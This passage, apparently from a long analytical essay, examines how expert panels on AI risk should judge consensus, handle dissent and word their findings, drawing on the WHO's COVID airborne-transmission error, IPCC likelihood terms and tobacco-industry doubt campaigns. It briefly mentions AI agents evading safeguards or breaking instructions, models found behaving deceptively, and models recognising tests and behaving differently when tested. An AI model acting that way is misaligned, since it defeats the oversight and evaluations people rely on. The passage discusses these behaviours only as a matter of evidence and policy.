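| Does about 95% of a large, international field agree? | Unknown | Probably not | No, for most figures worth debating |

Claim (a) comes closest to passing. The experiments that Uuk and colleagues reviewed and the findings of the 2026 Singapore Consensus both support it, and security incidents outside the laboratory add a different kind of evidence. Even LeCun seems to accept that those incidents happened and to dispute only what they mean.

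A panel could close the debate on this claim without a survey, because one well-documented case that outsiders can check is enough to establish it. Undisclosed logs might contain more cases, but they couldn't invalidate that one. The members would need a survey only if they also wanted to write that "scientists agree".

Claim (b) fails first on its wording, because the UN panel's statement that reliable methods are lacking goes further than (b) does. Someone could think that a reliable method exists and still accept that no method comes with a guarantee. The evidence partly converges, since researchers have found weaknesses both in methods for giving systems the intended goals and in methods for containing them. But some of the apparent agreement comes from reports that share a chair and several contributors.

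The existing survey evidence is also discouraging. In Field's survey, 35% of respondents agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Some of them may have been thinking of today's systems, so this isn't quite a denial of (b), but it suggests that a survey on (b) would fall well short of 95%. If the panel limited the version with an agreed failure rate to published methods and realistic tests, that version could pass the first three questions. The panel could then find out whether the wider field accepts it.

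Claim (c) fails almost everywhere. Field cites estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe that range from 99% (Yampolskiy) to effectively zero (LeCun). Experts also still disagreed widely after the 2026 Delphi study and the adversarial collaboration.

Experts also seem to disagree about more than probabilities. Miller thinks experts need a shared basic picture of what they are studying before their agreement can indicate knowledge. Field found that his respondents' answers fell into two clusters. Some saw future AI systems as tools that people can control, and others saw them as agents that may develop drives of their own. The correlations behind these clusters were often modest and the sample was small, so many researchers may hold a mix of both views. But if the clusters are real, experts who argue about a probability are partly arguing about what kind of thing AI is.

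A panel could still get 95% of experts to accept a version of (c) by choosing a convenient figure. Nearly everyone might agree that the chance of catastrophe this century exceeds one in a billion, and newspapers could then report that experts agree AI might cause a catastrophe. The panel should therefore fix the figure before it sees any estimates, and choose one that would affect somebody's decision.

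### Who counts as an expert on AI risk

The 95% test requires a defined group of experts, and there is no agreement on who counts as an expert on AI risk. Climate researchers form a fairly recognisable profession, but the people who study catastrophic AI risk include machine-learning researchers, security specialists, biologists, forecasters and philosophers, and many of them would not accept some of the others as experts.

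Whether a claim meets a 95% threshold can depend on who is surveyed. Suppose every safety researcher accepts a claim, but only 80% of other AI researchers do. A survey of equal numbers from each group would find 90% agreement. If safety researchers made up three-quarters of the sample, the survey would find 95% agreement, and the claim would pass.

Field's data suggest this is a real danger. He asked respondents to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Industry staff averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. The whole sample averaged 3.13, which is slight agreement, but an equal mix of academics and safety researchers would have averaged 2.42, which is clear disagreement. Field had only a handful of safety researchers, so the exact numbers could easily be off, but the gap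 is large.

Vickers and colleagues found that 93.5% of physicists agreed that a virus causes COVID-19, almost the same as the overall figure, so the choice of which fields to poll hardly mattered. But the cause was common knowledge by 2023. On a question where specialists and scientists in neighbouring fields read different papers, a panel can't expect the two groups to agree at similar rates.

Vickers and colleagues prefer broad surveys. They point out that scientists have used the idea of a "true expert" to exclude important voices, and that a small group of specialists may be an echo chamber. They add that how broad a survey should be depends on how many disciplines the statement draws on. By this standard, it would be reasonable to survey security researchers on claim (a), but claim (c) would need a much broader survey.

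The obvious places to find AI researchers have ties to the industry. Field drew most of his sample from NeurIPS authors, and Bommasani acknowledges that companies provide much of that conference's funding, that many of their employees attend, and that the make-up of its leadership also raises concerns about conflicts of interest. He thinks NeurIPS can manage these conflicts, as it already does when reviewing papers. Vickers and colleagues left out industry scientists, partly because their email addresses are hard to find. An AI survey that did the same would lose some of the people with the greatest financial stake, but also many who know the newest systems best.

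A panel can define several populations in advance, survey each of them, and publish the results separately. If a claim reaches the baseline in every group, the panel doesn't need to settle whose opinion counts. If only safety researchers accept it, the panel should report that instead of an average. Vickers and colleagues allowed this kind of comparison by recording each respondent's field and institution but not their name. To protect anonymity, they left out any category with fewer than ten scientists. To follow the same rule, a panel would have to recruit many more safety researchers than Field did.

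### When developers supply the evidence

A thought experiment from Miller fits AI uncomfortably well. In it, scientists agree that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. Population studies show no link, chemical studies suggest that smoke becomes less harmful in open air, and the studies have no obvious flaw in common. Then the scientists' funding is revealed, and tobacco companies paid for all of the studies. The results haven't changed, but the companies' influence may now explain the agreement better than knowledge does.

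If several AI developers report that their safeguards work, and a panel agrees based on those reports, outsiders are in much the same position as the people in Miller's example. Different kinds of tests would not solve the problem if developers designed and ran all of them.

How much trust a finding deserves also depends on whether it helps or hurts whoever reports it. A company that admits its agent broke an instruction is usually acting against its own interest, so the admission deserves more trust than a reassurance would. The admission deserves somewhat less trust if the company could benefit from seeming to have a very powerful model, or if it disclosed the incident only because someone else was about to.

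An expert body can label each piece of evidence by who produced it, set aside whatever only developers could have produced, and check whether its conclusion still holds. Claim (a) probably does, because outside researchers have run their own experiments on released models. Much of the case for (b) also remains, because anyone can examine the published methods. A developer might have a better, undisclosed method, but it would have strong commercial reasons to announce one that worked.

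Reassuring claims about a particular new model are much harder to settle, because they often rest on the company's own tests. Until outsiders can repeat those tests, a panel can report the company's results and say that nobody independent has confirmed them, but agreement among its members adds little evidence to what the company has reported.

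## Closing too early and closing too late

Even the most careful panel will sometimes treat a false claim as settled, or leave a true one open long after the evidence was good enough. If it demands more evidence before closing a debate, it will announce fewer falsehoods, but people will wait longer for warnings that turn out to be true.

### The case against closing early

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of dissent in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that a silenced opinion may be true, and that people who silence it assume they can't be wrong. A mostly false opinion may still contain some truth that the accepted view lacks. Even when the accepted view is completely right, people who never have to defend it tend to forget the reasons for it.

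Mill's last point matters for AI because a finding can depend on facts about particular models. Suppose a panel concludes that a safeguard works, based on tests that the models of the time couldn't recognise as tests. If a new model can recognise them, the tests no longer support that conclusion. Somebody is likely to notice this if critics keep asking why anyone trusts the safeguard. Otherwise, people may go on believing the conclusion.

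The philosopher Helen Longino adds, in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), that scientists often can't see their own background assumptions, so they need critics who don't share them. The community has to let those critics publish, respond to what they say, and give the qualified ones roughly equal standing. A panel that let its opponents speak freely but ignored them would fail Longino's test.

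Declaring a consensus makes disagreement riskier, because a doubter is then contradicting an official body rather than arguing with colleagues, and a grant committee may take that as a sign of poor judgment. Suppose 20% of a field openly doubts a claim, and half of those doubters go quiet once a panel calls it settled. An outsider will see doubt fall to 10% and may take this as confirmation of the claim, although nobody has changed their mind.

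Research can also narrow, as Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022) show for infectious disease in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*. For most of history, people blamed epidemics on bad air. In 1910 Charles Chapin, an American public health official who wanted doctors to take infection by contact seriously, judged airborne transmission very unlikely. His view prevailed, and for about five decades specialists thought the airborne route was minor or negligible for every major respiratory disease. In 1962 researchers demonstrated that tuberculosis, which experts had attributed to droplets, spreads through the air.

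Scientists still have to close most questions, because they would make no progress if they re-argued germ theory before every experiment. The danger is greatest when an official body closes a question that its advisers are poorly placed to judge, as the World Health Organization (WHO) did in 2020.

### The WHO and airborne COVID-19

On 11 February 2020 the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told reporters that the new coronavirus was airborne. He soon corrected himself, explaining that he had used "the military word". *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos, 2021) reports that WHO staff who advise on biological weapons treat an unknown respiratory germ as airborne until firm evidence shows otherwise. With COVID-19 the WHO did the opposite, announcing on Twitter on 28 March that "COVID-19 is NOT airborne" and describing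 claims to the contrary as misinformation.

The difference affected how people should protect themselves. Large droplets soon fall to the ground, so people can keep their distance, wash their hands and clean surfaces. Aerosols are finer particles that can float for hours, so people also need ventilation, air filters and close-fitting masks.

The WHO relied largely on an expert group on infection prevention and control. Greenhalgh and colleagues report that most of its members were hospital clinicians trained in infectious diseases, and that a leading member of its secretariat had recently led an international handwashing campaign. They argue that health authorities systematically kept aerosol scientists, typically chemists and engineers, off the influential committees.

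Some of these scientists had seen the problem early. On 7 February Junji Cao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told Lidia Morawska, an aerosol specialist in Australia, that he worried the airborne route might not be well recognised, according to *COVID 19 and Airborne Transmission* (2023). Morawska and others wrote to the WHO on 1 April, and in July a group of 239 scientists published an open letter. A WHO official replied that the organisation had been engaging with many of them since April, according to The Week's *As WHO accepts airborne route is possible, experts say ventilation is key* (2020). So the WHO heard the critics, but they had no part in writing its advice.

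The two groups also disagreed about what counted as evidence. Aerosol scientists pointed to measurements and mechanisms. For example, *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* cites findings that speaking and singing produce few droplets but many aerosols, and that almost everyone who tried to grow the virus from surfaces had failed. Clinicians trained in evidence-based medicine tend to give such studies less weight than randomised trials. In a brief published three days after the open letter, the WHO called the aerosol studies flawed and concluded that nobody had demonstrated this kind of transmission.

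In an August 2020 letter, *Use of medical face masks versus particulate respirators*, Conly, Seto and colleagues wrote on behalf of the expert group that the evidence supported droplets and contact as the main routes of transmission. Greenhalgh and colleagues found that the letter backed this with only three reports, on one family, one hospital patient and one flight on which nobody caught the virus. If that is right, the group demanded much better evidence for the airborne theory than for its own.

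The WHO also relied on an observation that could hardly separate the two theories. People mostly caught the virus from someone nearby, and officials took this as a sign of droplets. But aerosols are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out. Bayes' rule shows how little the observation should have changed anyone's mind:

odds of droplets after = odds of droplets before × P(observation | droplets) / P(observation | aerosols)

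Suppose the chance of seeing mostly close-range infection is 90% if droplets dominate and 80% if aerosols do. Someone who starts with even odds and sees this pattern should raise the probability of droplets only to about 53%.

The WHO changed its position in small steps, which Jimenez and colleagues trace.

| Date | The WHO's position |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | The virus is not airborne, except during certain medical procedures |
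| July 2020 | Wider airborne spread is possible, but nobody has demonstrated it |
| November 2020 | People should ventilate indoor spaces (no explanation for the change) |
| April 2021 | Aerosols are important (the word "airborne" does not appear) |
| December 2021 | The virus is airborne at short and long range (on one web page) |

The correction took 21 months, and the WHO never ran a major campaign to publicise it. Meanwhile, other authorities took similar positions and enforced them. In June 2020 Quebec's director of public health banned health workers from wearing N95 masks, which filter out aerosols, except during a few procedures. The nurses' union challenged the ban at a labour tribunal and won in March 2021. In British Columbia, school officials in one district had classroom windows screwed shut after teachers opened them for ventilation.

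The Irish Times' *UK’s NHS ‘teetered on brink of collapse’ during Covid pandemic, inquiry finds* (2026) reports that Britain's official inquiry concluded in March 2026 that early infection control was flawed because it assumed the virus spread by physical contact. Barry Jones, speaking for CATA, an alliance of health workers' groups, had told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that a government advisory group identified aerosols as a likely route on 14 April 2020 and was ignored. CATA reports that the inquiry severely criticised the make-up and decision-making of the cell that wrote the British guidance. GMHC's *Expectations from the COVID Inquiry* (2026), by workplace safety campaigners, says the cell never released its minutes.

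Most of the detailed history comes from people who argued for the airborne theory, including Greenhalgh and Jimenez, so it may be unfair to the clinicians. Nature's *Why the WHO Took Two Years to Say COVID is Airborne* (2022) cites May Chu, who co-wrote the expert group's letter, as explaining that the WHO tends to be conservative to avoid publishing information that later proves wrong. That would be a good reason for saying little in March 2020, when the evidence was incomplete, but it doesn't explain a flat denial. The WHO could have said it did not yet know how much the virus spread through the air.

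### The case against waiting

A panel that never closed a debate would avoid the WHO's mistake, but it would leave governments facing Bengio and colleagues' evidence dilemma indefinitely. Scientists can be very slow to agree. Svante Arrhenius first estimated how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet in 1896, and something like a scientific consensus emerged about eighty years later. In a 2026 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a writer worried about AI catastrophe uses this example to ask whether scientists can agree about AI in time.

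The essay compares science to a court that excludes hearsay. Strict rules of evidence delay some true conclusions, but they let people with different starting beliefs agree on a common set of facts. The author would keep the rules, because looser ones would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than well-designed AI laws. But the author also fears that science may be too slow for AI. For example, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow programmers down. When its researchers tried to study tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down because participants left or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI.

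The author is still fairly hopeful because researchers now have real AI agents to test and could answer many questions quickly. That hope seems justified for the question of whether agents evade safeguards, but less so for the probability of catastrophe.

Waiting also gives interested parties time to make strong evidence look weak. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how the tobacco industry did this. In December 1953, after studies had linked smoking to cancer, the heads of the big American tobacco companies met a public relations firm in New York. They told the public that the question was open and promised to pay for more research, rather than trying to prove that cigarettes were safe. An executive wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo explaining the strategy.

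Some of the same people later used similar methods on climate change. Frederick Seitz, a distinguished physicist, helped the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds distribute money for medical research. He also helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, which from 1989 disputed the evidence that humans were warming the planet. The campaigners only had to keep the debate going, because governments were unlikely to impose costly rules while voters thought scientists disagreed.

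The tobacco companies cast doubt on a finding that good evidence supported. AI companies could do the same, but nobody has comparable evidence on the chance of an AI catastrophe, so a company that calls that figure uncertain is correct. The comparison fits better if a company disputes documented incidents, or keeps asking for more studies while withholding the logs that would resolve the dispute.

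### Whether panels can tell honest dissent from dishonest

If a panel could identify dishonest dissent, it could ignore the tobacco lobbyists and still listen to the aerosol scientists. The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that attempts to identify such dissent don't work reliably and can do harm.

Judging dissenters by whether they are acting in bad faith is unreliable, because outsiders can rarely see motives and a person with bad motives can still make a good point. Funders with a stake in the results can also support good science. The Reynolds programme that Seitz oversaw funded Stanley Prusiner, who went on to win a Nobel Prize for discovering prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease.

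Another test is whether dissenters follow accepted scientific standards, but those standards may be part of the dispute. In 2020, the aerosol scientists were right, but their evidence was weak by the standards of many hospital clinicians, and the WHO labelled their conclusion misinformation. A panel that applied those clinicians' standards would have dismissed them.

Some philosophers look instead at who would suffer if the dissenters were wrong. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed in 2015 that dissent is harmful when, among other things, it breaks established standards and protects producers at the public's expense. These criteria fit the tobacco campaign well but work less well when both sides claim to protect the public. After the Quebec ruling, for example, 109 health professionals signed a letter arguing that close-fitting masks could injure and exhaust the workers who wore them.

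De Melo-Martín and Intemann also worry that scientists who fear being mistaken for cranks will keep quiet. They think policymakers should spend less effort policing dissent and more making scientific institutions trustworthy. They add that many disputes that look scientific are really about values.

This is persuasive as a warning against excluding people, but it doesn't help a busy panel choose which of a thousand objections to read. A panel can still sort objections by their arguments rather than by who makes them. It can publish one answer to a recurring objection and require everyone, including its own members, to disclose their funding. If a critic repeats the objection without addressing the answer, the panel can reasonably move on without deciding whether the critic is honest. The aerosol scientists would probably have done well under this rule, since they replied to the WHO's points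 in detail. The rule only works if the people who judge the answers understand the subject, so it can't make up for a badly chosen panel.

### Agreement reached by weakening the claim

A panel that closes neither too early nor too late can still agree on a claim so weak that it misleads. In 2001 the UN's climate panel projected that the sea would rise by 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. Its 2007 assessment projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The upper figure had fallen even though scientists had become more worried about the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica.

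The main ranges in the 2007 report left out possible future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, because the authors thought nobody understood it well enough to model. They disclosed this and noted that faster flow could add 10 to 20 centimetres or possibly more. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues objected in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that readers who saw only the headline figures would think the worst case had improved. They argued that the panel's emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to the numbers its authors could agree on and away from a less likely but much more damaging outcome. In 2013 the panel projected a rise of 52 to 98 centimetres by 2100 under high emissions.

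The 2001 and 2007 ranges cover slightly different periods and treat uncertainty differently, so leaving out the ice did not cause all of the drop. The authors had a reasonable scientific motive for the omission, since they would have had to guess at any figure. But readers could easily take it for a prediction that the ice would remain stable.

Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that this was part of a wider pattern. They reviewed earlier climate predictions and concluded that scientists had more often underestimated changes than exaggerated them, a tendency they call "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, and they expect more criticism for a false alarm than for an estimate that turns out too low. There are exceptions, such as the same 2007 assessment's incorrect suggestion that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Oppenheimer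 and Oreskes both worked on the 2013 paper, so it isn't fully independent support for the earlier argument.

When a panel must agree unanimously, the phrasing of a claim can determine whether it weakens into something reassuring or something terrifying. In the earlier Delphi example, five experts put the chance of a catastrophe between 1% and 64%. If they have to agree on "the chance is at least X", the highest figure they can print is 1%. If the sentence is "the chance is at most X", the lowest is 64%.

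AI experts may not share climate scientists' tendency to understate risks, since many have signed warnings about extinction. But a panel that needs every member's agreement may still produce a mild text, as Ressa suggested the UN panel had.

### Charges of exclusion in the AI debate

People on both sides of the AI debate complain that the other side has tried to shut them out. Those worried about AI have made this complaint for more than a decade. In 2014 Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy surveyed proposed responses to catastrophic risk from advanced AI, and had to answer the argument that it was too distant to deserve attention. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, accused critics of trying to "delegitimise" the debate instead of arguing about it, and complained that an American think tank had called people such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". Eden took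 a better approach in a 2013 book, in which he and his co-editors followed each essay about superintelligent machines with a short rebuttal.

By 2025 such dismissals were coming from the American government. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that February that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In October David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to get regulations that suited it. Anthropic does have commercial interests, so the charge isn't absurd, but the company's evidence could be sound even if Sacks was right about its motives. In 2026 the Planned Obsolescence author was still asking people not to treat "speculative" as another word for "wrong", but accepted that speculative claims should carry less official weight than established ones.

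Sceptics have complaints too. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) lists insults that sceptics have aimed at people like him, including "paranoid" and "pseudoscientific". He calls the most extreme sceptics "AI Risk Deniers" and compares them to climate change deniers. He defines denial as unwarranted doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk", and wants researchers to publicly criticise it.

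That definition assumes a consensus that Yampolskiy doesn't establish. He relies mainly on open letters and on agreement within the AI safety community, but many people join that community because they are already worried. He also discounts sceptics who lack training in AI safety, which includes most AI researchers, and sceptics whose careers depend on AI. Each objection has some merit, but together they leave very few people entitled to disagree. For future systems, though, he accepts that "skepticism" is a reasonable word because the evidence is weaker, and he describes the sceptics as smart and ethical.

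He also quotes a panel that the main American association for AI research convened in 2009, whose members were sceptical overall about large-scale loss of control. If funders had treated that view as settled, they might have refused to pay for the research that later found models behaving deceptively. But treating today's warnings as settled and excluding the people who doubt them would be just as premature.

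Critics inside the field have also felt pressure. Zoe Cremer said in 2021 that she and Luke Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over their paper criticising the study of existential risk. The arguments over the paper were partly about whether publishing it would cost them funding.

A related complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from other harms. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues responded to the May 2023 extinction statement by arguing that governments have limited attention and should focus it on surveillance, disinformation and similar problems. They support some research on extinction risk but oppose making that risk a global priority. In 2026, critics of the UN panel raised similar concerns about emphasis, as did O'Donovan and colleagues.

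The best direct evidence goes against the crowding-out claim, at least for public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) found, in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, that those who read about existential risk became more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. The experiments don't show how legislators divide their time or funders divide their budgets, which is where Richards and colleagues' argument is strongest.

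### Acting while the question stays open

Governments can sometimes avoid choosing between early and late closure by acting on a risk while scientists keep arguing about it. Japan did something like this in early 2020. Greenhalgh and colleagues report that its government made no firm early statement about how COVID-19 spread. It traced clusters of cases to the places where people caught the virus, and acted early on the possibility of airborne spread. Japan had far fewer deaths than Western countries, though more than Taiwan. It also closed its borders and imposed long quarantines, so nobody can say how much its approach to airborne spread helped.

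A simple calculation shows why a government may not need a settled probability. Suppose a safeguard costs C and would prevent a share r of a loss L. On expected cost alone, the safeguard is worth having if the probability p of the loss satisfies:

p > C / (r × L)

If the safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent half of a $1 trillion loss, it is worth having when p exceeds 0.2%. An expert who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 20% can both support it. If the safeguard costs $50 billion, p has to exceed 10%, and the same two experts will disagree. So the approach works well for cheap measures, but governments still need an answer to the open question before they choose expensive ones, such as a long ban.

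The calculation also fails when people treat the loss as infinite, because any probability above zero then justifies any measure to prevent it. Richards and colleagues compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because being wrong would mean eternal damnation. They also expect warning signs in time, since an AI system would need people until factories, mines and power stations were fully automated. That gives governments a reason to hold off on the most drastic measures. But someone has to notice the signs and act on them, which is harder if models behave differently when people test them.

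Some American states have already passed laws without settling the probability of catastrophe. California requires the developers of the most advanced models to publish assessments of catastrophic risk, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the risk of events that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Legislators only had to agree that such events were worth watching for. But because there is no accepted method for estimating the risk, companies' assessments can be hard to compare. Jackson and colleagues also note that many safety thresholds use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, without the number a regulator would need to enforce them.

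Governments must also decide who has to prove what. *Science for Pandemic Preparedness* reports that a panel that reviewed the pandemic thought the WHO should have told countries to assume the virus passed between people until evidence showed otherwise. Shifting the burden of proof suited that question because evidence could answer it within weeks. No AI developer could prove with known methods that a system could never escape control, so requiring that proof would amount to a ban. A requirement to keep serious failures below a stated rate would be easier to meet, but somebody would have to choose the rate.

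Officials also find it hard to act on a risk without hiding the reason or overstating it. When the WHO began promoting ventilation in November 2020, it didn't explain that the virus might be airborne, and organisations kept spending money on disinfecting surfaces and installing plastic screens. An AI agency might make the opposite mistake and present a precaution as proof of danger. If the precaution then worked and nothing happened, sceptics could say the danger had never been real, and the agency would have trouble showing otherwise.

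## Writing the statement: confidence, dissent and reopening

Officials are less likely to hide or overstate a danger if a panel has made clear how sure its members are. Most people will see only a sentence or two of a panel's report, usually in a news story, so members need to state their doubts in the same sentences as their findings.

### The climate panel's terms

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has the best-known system for doing this. Bommasani explains that its authors seek agreement through repeated discussion instead of voting. When they can't agree, they use standard terms to tell readers how uncertain a finding is.

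Under the IPCC's 2010 guidance, written by Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues, authors separately rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into a level of confidence on a five-step scale from very low to very high. If they can also estimate a probability, they choose a likelihood term from a fixed list.

| Likelihood term | Probability |
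|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

An AI panel should publish its separate ratings for evidence and agreement as well as the combined confidence level. "Medium confidence" might mean that there is plenty of evidence but experts interpret it differently, or that the evidence is thin but nobody disputes it. More research would probably help in the second case, but in the first a government would do better to ask what the experts disagree about.

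The likelihood terms are poorly suited to catastrophic risk. Under the table, Bengio's 20% estimate would count as "unlikely" and a 10% chance of human extinction could count as "very unlikely", though both labels sound reassuring. The lowest term also covers everything from zero to 1%, so risks of one in a hundred and one in a billion could get the same label.

Readers also misjudge the terms. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues asked volunteers what probabilities they thought sentences from IPCC reports were meant to convey. The answers were closer to 50% than the official ranges, so volunteers took "very likely" to mean something less probable than the IPCC intended, and "very unlikely" something more probable. A later study by Budescu's team found the same pattern across 24 countries. Printing the numerical range next to the term brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

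Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011 that people read the same word for probability as meaning a higher probability when the outcome is more severe. This would be a particular problem for a panel writing about catastrophe. The panel can avoid most of it by giving the probability as a number.

### Approval line by line

Scientists write the IPCC's full reports, but governments approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. Tucker and colleagues call this the most serious problem for the IPCC's independence. The scientists attend the approval sessions and can resist changes that conflict with the full report, but governments can still soften or remove sentences.

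At a meeting in Madrid in 1995, the delegates argued at length over which adjective should describe the human influence on climate. They settled on "discernible" instead of "appreciable", the word in an earlier draft. In 2014, governments removed charts of emissions by country income group from the summary of a report. The charts remained in the full report, which far fewer people read.

In return, governments that have approved a summary can't easily dismiss it later as the opinion of a few scientists. By contrast, members of the UN's AI panel control their own text, but no government has committed to accepting it. They could get part of the benefit of government approval, while keeping control of the final wording, by asking governments which sentences are unclear and publishing every change they make in response.

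### What the radiation geneticists left out

In the 1950s, amid public alarm about fallout from bomb tests, the US National Academy of Sciences brought together a panel of American geneticists to assess the danger of radiation. The panel had no standard terms for uncertainty. Its members separately estimated how many children in later generations would suffer if the population received a given dose. They had hoped for similar answers, but their estimates differed by a factor of a thousand. Their summary, published in June 1956, left out this spread, which was what readers most needed to know.

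The panel recommended that people receive, on average, no more than 10 roentgens of man-made radiation to the reproductive organs by age 30. It also said that genetic harm rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe threshold. If so, experts who disagree a thousandfold about the harm from a given dose must disagree just as much about which dose would keep harm below a given level. The limit of 10 roentgens therefore could not have come from a calculation they all shared, although a reader might easily have thought it did.

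The geneticists did agree that any dose does some harm and that people should receive as little as possible. They could have printed that useful conclusion next to the range of their estimates.

*Explicating different ways of consensus making* draws two warnings from John Beatty's study of the group, *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006). Scientists may simplify so much that they leave out important information, and they may agree to keep a dispute from the public.

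AI experts could feel the same temptation, since companies that oppose regulation would welcome a divided panel. But the geneticists' apparent unity gave them little control over what followed. Politicians used the report for a range of purposes, and scientists who had taken part became disaffected.

### Turning ten estimates into one

A panel can also hide a disagreement without meaning to, by combining its members' estimates into a single figure. Suppose eight members of a panel put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and two put it at 30%. The median is 1%. The mean is much higher:

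(8 × 1% + 2 × 30%) / 10 = 6.8%

Some forecasters prefer to average the log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. They are about −4.60 for 1% and −0.85 for 30%:

(8 × −4.60 + 2 × −0.85) / 10 ≈ −3.85

Converting −3.85 back into a probability gives about 2%.

Each method has a weakness. The median does not reflect how worried the minority is, and would still be 1% if the two members had said 99%. The mean is reasonable for a government that thinks each member is equally likely to have the right figure, but the two worried members contribute 6 of its 6.8 percentage points. Averaging log-odds gives anyone who is extremely confident a lot of influence. If one of the eight changed her estimate from 1% to one in a million, the combined figure would fall from about 2% to 0.8%, but the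 mean would barely change.

The choice of method can determine what a government does. On expected cost alone, a $20 billion safeguard that would prevent half of a $1 trillion loss is worth buying if the probability of the loss exceeds 4%. A government would buy it if shown only the mean, but not if shown only the median or the log-odds figure.

None of the ten members believes the chance is 2% or 6.8%, so they should report the spread: "Eight of us put the chance at about 1%, and two at about 30%." They should also give the reasons on both sides. If the two worried members are the only security specialists, for example, a reader may want to give them more weight than a simple count would.

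### Ways to record a disagreement

A single agreed text is easy for journalists and ministers to quote, but the panel's members may have agreed only because they made it weak, as with the climate panel's sea-level figures. *Explicating different ways of consensus making* describes how the biochemist Peter Mitchell published a table to show that experts were coming round to his theory of how cells produce energy. The version they had accepted was so minimal that some of the theory's strongest opponents endorsed it too. The table also listed some colleagues as half convinced by the theory, when they actually believed that only half of it was right. Mitchell's theory later won him a Nobel Prize, so a claim of consensus can be misleading even when the idea behind it is sound.

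Another option is to publish a vote. In *Institutional Design for Socially Robust Knowledge*, Guston argues that voting is a better way than consensus for scientists to express their judgment. His example is the US government's list of substances that cause cancer.

In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed banning saccharin after a Canadian study found that it caused bladder cancer in rats. Consumers protested because saccharin was the last sugar substitute on sale. Congress suspended the ban, and the following year it ordered health officials to regularly publish a list of carcinogens. The National Toxicology Program, which produces the list, has several committees vote in turn on each substance. Since the 1990s one of those committees has met in public. The votes are advisory, so officials remain responsible for the decision.

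In 1997 the public committee voted 4 to 3 to keep saccharin on the list, and the government removed it in 2000. Readers can tell from the count that the question was close, which they couldn't tell from "the committee concluded." But the count doesn't explain why members disagreed.

A minority statement can give the reasons for dissent. The most famous example is probably the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. He reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. A single average would have hidden that the engineers generally thought the risk was much higher than the managers did. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, which is much closer to the engineers' figure.

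Minority statements can also make a weak objection look important. A panel can reduce this risk by stating how many members support the objection and printing the majority's reply beside it. The International AI Safety Report's original rules let advisers record dissent in a footnote or an appendix but didn't require a reply.

According to Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Longino accepts that people with incompatible background assumptions may rationally disagree forever, while the philosopher Philip Kitcher denies this. If Longino is right, a panel shouldn't treat a lasting minority statement as a sign that it needs more meetings.

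Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, suggest a way for a panel to state a single position while acknowledging dissent. They build on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea of *joint acceptance*, in which members openly agree to let a claim stand as the group's position. A member can do this without believing the claim, much as a hiring committee member who voted for another candidate can accept the committee's choice. But under Gilbert's account, members are not supposed to contradict the group's position openly afterwards, so outsiders may never learn that some of them disagreed.

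Beatty and Moore add the condition that members let the claim stand because they think the group deliberated well, which they call *deliberative acceptance*. The dissenters' views remain visible, and the panel can use them as evidence of its care. Readers learn that the claim faced a serious alternative, that its opponents had a fair hearing, and that even they agreed to let it stand. *Should We Aim for Consensus?* argues that a lack of unanimity is no reason to doubt a group's authority, and that demanding unanimity harms both deliberation and transparency.

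*Explicating different ways of consensus making* objects that this is too much to expect of the minority, who may not feel they had a fair hearing or may be unwilling to give in. It also points out that sometimes no position has the support of even half the group. A panel can deal with both difficulties by reporting them honestly. If the dissenters think the process was unfair, the panel can publish that objection. If no view has a majority, it can list the views and how many members hold each.

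The UN panel tells readers that its members need not endorse every point. This disclaimer resembles deliberative acceptance but lacks its main benefit. Readers learn that members may disagree, but not on which points or whether the dissenters thought the panel had listened to them.

### The UN panel's brief of September 2026

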